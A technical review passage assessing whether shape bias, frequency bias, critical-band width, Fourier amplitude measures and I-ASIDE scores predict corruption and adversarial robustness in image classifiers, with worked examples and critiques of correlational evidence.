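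No bias predicted accuracy on all four. Models with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, and this correlation was strong. Low-frequency bias rose with adversarial robustness but had no meaningful correlation with the other groups when they considered all the models together. The individual results show why a single bias predicts so little:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
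|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 0.63 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 0.56 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 52.6% |

The model trained only on stylised images has the highest shape bias in the table but the lowest accuracy under attack. The model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest low-frequency bias, yet the model with a training budget of 1/255 is 26 points more accurate under attack. Among models without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with performance on the concepts group, but that group partly tests familiarity with stylised images. The model trained on such images averages 21 points more than the original model on this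 group, and 18 of those points come from the stylised photographs.

Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack first rises with shape bias and then falls. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance between shape and texture may work best. But stronger adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which limits accuracy under attack. As the training budget rises from 0.5/255 to 8/255, shape bias rises from 0.37 to 0.72, and the share of clean accuracy that survives the attack rises from 88% to 96%. The fall in accuracy under attack therefore reflects the loss of clean accuracy, and there is no sign that a strong shape bias makes a model easier to attack.

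The attack was also weak. Its budget was 0.5/255 but its step size was 2/255, so each step pushed pixel values to an edge of the permitted range. The original ResNet-50 kept 18.4% accuracy, slightly more than Bai and colleagues found for a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack with about half the budget. A stronger attack might favour models with larger training budgets and so change the correlations.

The most surprising result was that high-frequency bias had moderate to strong positive correlations with every group except PGD, where the correlation was negative. Yet even the highest-scoring model recognised only about 9% of images from their high frequencies alone, and 42 of the 48 models had a bias of 0.02 or less. Most of the adversarially trained models had a bias of zero, and many of them had low clean accuracy, so the correlation may largely reflect a difference between training methods. Gavrikov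 and Keuper add that accuracy stopped rising, or even fell, once a model had some ability to use high frequencies. They also suspect that models may be exploiting accidental patterns in the datasets.

The study used raw accuracy instead of effective robustness. Clean accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding stylised images and PGD, so any bias that rises with clean accuracy will tend to correlate with corruption robustness too. Gavrikov and Keuper also accepted every correlation with a p-value below 0.05. With six measures and four groups of tests, there are 24 correlations, and about one would pass by chance even if no bias mattered. Both problems make false positives more likely, so the finding that no bias predicts everything is more secure than the individual correlations.

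In an appendix, Gavrikov and Keuper add ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet. These come from five lines of work, including DeiT, DINO, masked autoencoders and sharpness-aware minimisation. Plotting them beside the ResNet-50s allows a rough comparison, but there are too few training methods to establish a separate trend for ViTs.

### The critical band

The critical band comes from research on hearing and human vision. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used it to compare 14 people with 76 networks. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise to one octave of frequencies at a time (an octave is a doubling, such as from 14 to 28 cycles per image). The people and the networks sorted the images into 16 categories.

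For each octave, the team found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and took its width at half height as the band's width. The human band was about one octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, so noise that barely affected people could still make the networks fail.

Ordinary networks with narrower bands tended to have higher accuracy under a PGD attack. The trend reversed in adversarially trained networks, where the more robust networks tended to have wider bands. Across all the networks together, band width did not correlate significantly with adversarial robustness.

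Pooling groups can also reverse a trend completely. Here are six hypothetical networks:

| Network | Training | Band width in octaves | Accuracy under attack | Rank by width | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary | 3 | 6% | 1 | 3 |
| B | ordinary | 4 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| C | ordinary | 5 | 4% | 3 | 1 |
| D | adversarial | 6 | 60% | 4 | 6 |
| E | adversarial | 7 | 55% | 5 | 5 |
| F | adversarial | 8 | 50% | 6 | 4 |

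Within each group, a wider band always goes with lower accuracy, so the rank correlation is −1. For all six networks together, the squared rank differences add up to 16, and the correlation is $1 - 96/210$, or +0.54. The pooled correlation is positive only because adversarial training both widens the band and greatly raises accuracy. It therefore gives no reason to expect that widening network A's band would make it more robust.

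Among the real adversarially trained networks, band width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under attack. This result is less secure than it looks, because the group has at most ten networks, all ResNet-50s from one series. With ten networks, three unrelated measures would explain a third of the variance on average by chance. An appendix lists three of the ten as too inaccurate on low-contrast images to test, and with seven networks the chance figure rises to half. However, the separate trends for width and peak sensitivity did pass a much stricter significance threshold, which Subramanian and colleagues had adjusted for the number of tests.

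Their main attack allowed very large perturbations, up to 0.1, or about 25/255. When they repeated the test with the common limit of 4/255, the correlation disappeared for adversarially trained networks but remained for ordinary ones. They think the weaker attack was too easy for the adversarially trained networks, which all had similar accuracy under it.

The measurement is also coarse. Each combination of frequency and noise strength had only about 31 images, and the thresholds could take only five values. As a result, networks as different as DenseNet-169 and EfficientNet-B0 had identical fitted curves.

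Gavrikov and Keuper tried to improve the test by using all 1,000 classes, running all 50,000 validation images for each combination, and adjusting for each model's accuracy on low-contrast images. Narrower bands then correlated with higher clean accuracy and corruption robustness, and wider bands with higher adversarial robustness. The centre of the band did not correlate with any of these measures. However, their results did not correlate with those of the original 16-category test on the same models. About a dozen models still shared a width of 4.74 octaves, and one had a width of 10.46, although there are fewer than seven octaves between one cycle and the maximum of 112. Because the two versions of the test give such different results, a correlation found with one of them may not describe a stable property of the networks.

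Subramanian and colleagues have causal evidence that adversarial training widens the band, because the networks in that series differ only in the strength of that training. This does not show that the wider band makes the networks robust, since the training could cause the widening and the robustness separately. The team suggests narrowing the band to improve robustness and leaves the question of cause to further experiments.

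### Fourier measures and effective robustness

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out of Line*, looked for properties that could explain why some models have more effective robustness than others. They used the Fourier transform to separate each image into phases and amplitudes (the magnitudes of the waves). They then replaced the amplitudes $a_0$ of one image gradually with the amplitudes $a_1$ of another:

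$$a_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,a_0+\lambda\, a_1, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The phases stayed the same, so people could still recognise the original object. Each pair of images gave a path of 100 steps. One measure, the consistent distance, is the first step at which the model's prediction changes. If a model predicts "dog" for the first 60 images and "wolf" for the next, the distance is 61. Another measure is how much the predicted probabilities fluctuate along the path. The team also made paths that changed the phases, which destroyed the content of the image.

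For 33 CLIP models, the amplitude measures often explained at least 90% of the variance in accuracy on shifted data. Clean accuracy was a much poorer predictor for these models than for most others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are more robust partly because changes in amplitude affect them less.

But these 33 models are far from independent. They were made from only three original CLIP ViTs, by averaging each one's weights before and after fine-tuning in different proportions. As the proportion changes, many properties of the model are likely to change smoothly along with its accuracy, so almost any of them could appear to be an excellent predictor within each series.

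The amplitude measures also resemble the outcome they predict. Replacing an image's amplitudes is a kind of corruption, so a model whose prediction stays the same has passed a robustness test. The measures could still help predict results on other corruptions, but they are weaker as explanations because they don't show why the model tolerates changes in amplitude.

The predictions were less reliable for other models. In CIFAR-10 networks with many of their weights removed, the Fourier measures sometimes predicted accuracy on shifted images but explained little of the variation in accuracy on most high-frequency corruptions. The size of the model's gradient also rarely predicted accuracy well. No measure, including clean accuracy, was consistently the best predictor across all the experiments.

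### Scoring the importance of each frequency band

Another method, I-ASIDE, measures how much each frequency band contributes to a classifier's predictions. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) divides the spectrum into eight bands and tests all 256 combinations of bands on 200 images, setting the frequencies outside each combination to zero. The value $v(S)$ of a combination $S$ is the average rise in the log probability of the correct label, compared with an image in which every band is set to zero.

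They then divide the credit among the bands with Shapley values, a method from game theory. With $M$ bands, the credit for band $i$ is

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{1}{M\binom{M-1}{|S|}}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big),$$

where the sum covers every combination that leaves out band $i$. Suppose there are only two bands. The low band alone is worth 3, the high band alone is worth 1, and together they are worth 6. The low band adds 3 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second, so its credit is 4. The high band adds 1 or 3, so its credit is 2. Unlike a test that removes one band at a time, this method takes account of bands that are useful only in combination.

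To get a single robustness score, Luo and colleagues rescale the credits to add up to one, then take a weighted sum in which each band's weight is 0.75 times that of the band below it. The score is the size of the difference between this sum and the sum for a model that uses every band equally. Because the score ignores the direction of the difference, a model that relied only on the highest band would get more than half the score of one that relied only on the lowest.

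The scores correlated with published mCE values and with the change in the correct label's probability under noise, blur, FGSM and PGD. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T clustered together and scored higher than most of the CNNs, though EfficientNet, a CNN, had a comparable score. A chapter of *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* includes the same ranking and attributes it to ViTs making more use of low frequencies, which many corruptions and attacks damage less relative to the strength of the image.

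Luo and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 to give the best correlation with robustness, so the correlations are not an independent test of the score. Having only one adjustable number limits the risk of overfitting, but a fair test would fix the factor first and then measure the correlation on new models. The change in probability also depends on the model's initial confidence. A model that starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 loses 0.6, while one that starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2 loses 0.2, even though its final prediction is worse.

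The models in this comparison differ in architecture, training and clean accuracy. Low-frequency bias did not predict corruption robustness across Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50s, so these differences may explain part of the I-ASIDE correlation. The results could also disagree because the two methods measure low-frequency use differently, or because a real effect of architecture would not appear among models with the same architecture. Removing frequency bands can confuse a classifier in the same way as a black mask, so a ViT may score well partly because it copes better with unfamiliar images.

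### What a causal test would require

Correlations across many models can help researchers choose which properties to test. To test whether a property affects robustness, researchers change that property while keeping the training images and clean accuracy the same, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

Suppose that, among models with the same clean accuracy, a median error 10 points lower on the Fourier heat map is associated with 4 points more accuracy on ImageNet-C. If low sensitivity to added waves causes the gain, reducing the error by 5 points should raise accuracy by about 2 points. A researcher could reduce the error with a fixed blur before the first layer, with a penalty in the training loss, or by changing the first layer's filters. Each method has its own side effects, but if sensitivity is the cause, all three should give about the same gain for the same change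 in sensitivity. Gains of 0, 2 and 6 points would suggest that the side effects matter more.

The researcher should also restore the original sensitivity and check whether the gain disappears. For instance, after training with a penalty, further training could reverse the change in sensitivity while keeping clean accuracy constant. If the model stayed just as robust, the gain must have come from something else the penalty changed.

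*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam et al., 2021) partly tested whether shape bias predicts robustness. Earlier research had found that training on stylised images increased both shape bias and corruption robustness. Mummadi and colleagues also increased shape bias by training on edge maps, which keep an object's outlines but remove its texture. They used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes.

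On 400 images with conflicting cues, the standard network chose the shape 63 times. The count rose to 144 after training with stylised images and 155 after training with edge maps. When the edge-map network was also trained with randomised style in its internal features, it chose the shape 193 times. Both kinds of training gave the same accuracy on ordinary images, but only the stylised images considerably improved robustness to corruptions.

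Mummadi and colleagues also combined edges, styles and natural texture in different ways. Stylised edges without natural texture gave the highest shape bias. Blending the stylised edges with the original photographs gave the best corruption robustness but greatly reduced shape bias. They conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product. The experiment is good evidence that raising shape bias is not enough to improve corruption robustness, at least in a small CNN. However, it changed the training images, so it does not meet every condition of the full test.

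Some more recent experiments meet other conditions. For example, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* changed attention by graded amounts at matched clean accuracy.

Mannes came closest to undoing a change by weakening a trained ViT's positional encoding, but the unfamiliar input may itself have caused errors. A useful control would disturb the patch vectors by the same amount while keeping their positional information. If fragility rose just as much, the loss of positional information could not be the main cause.
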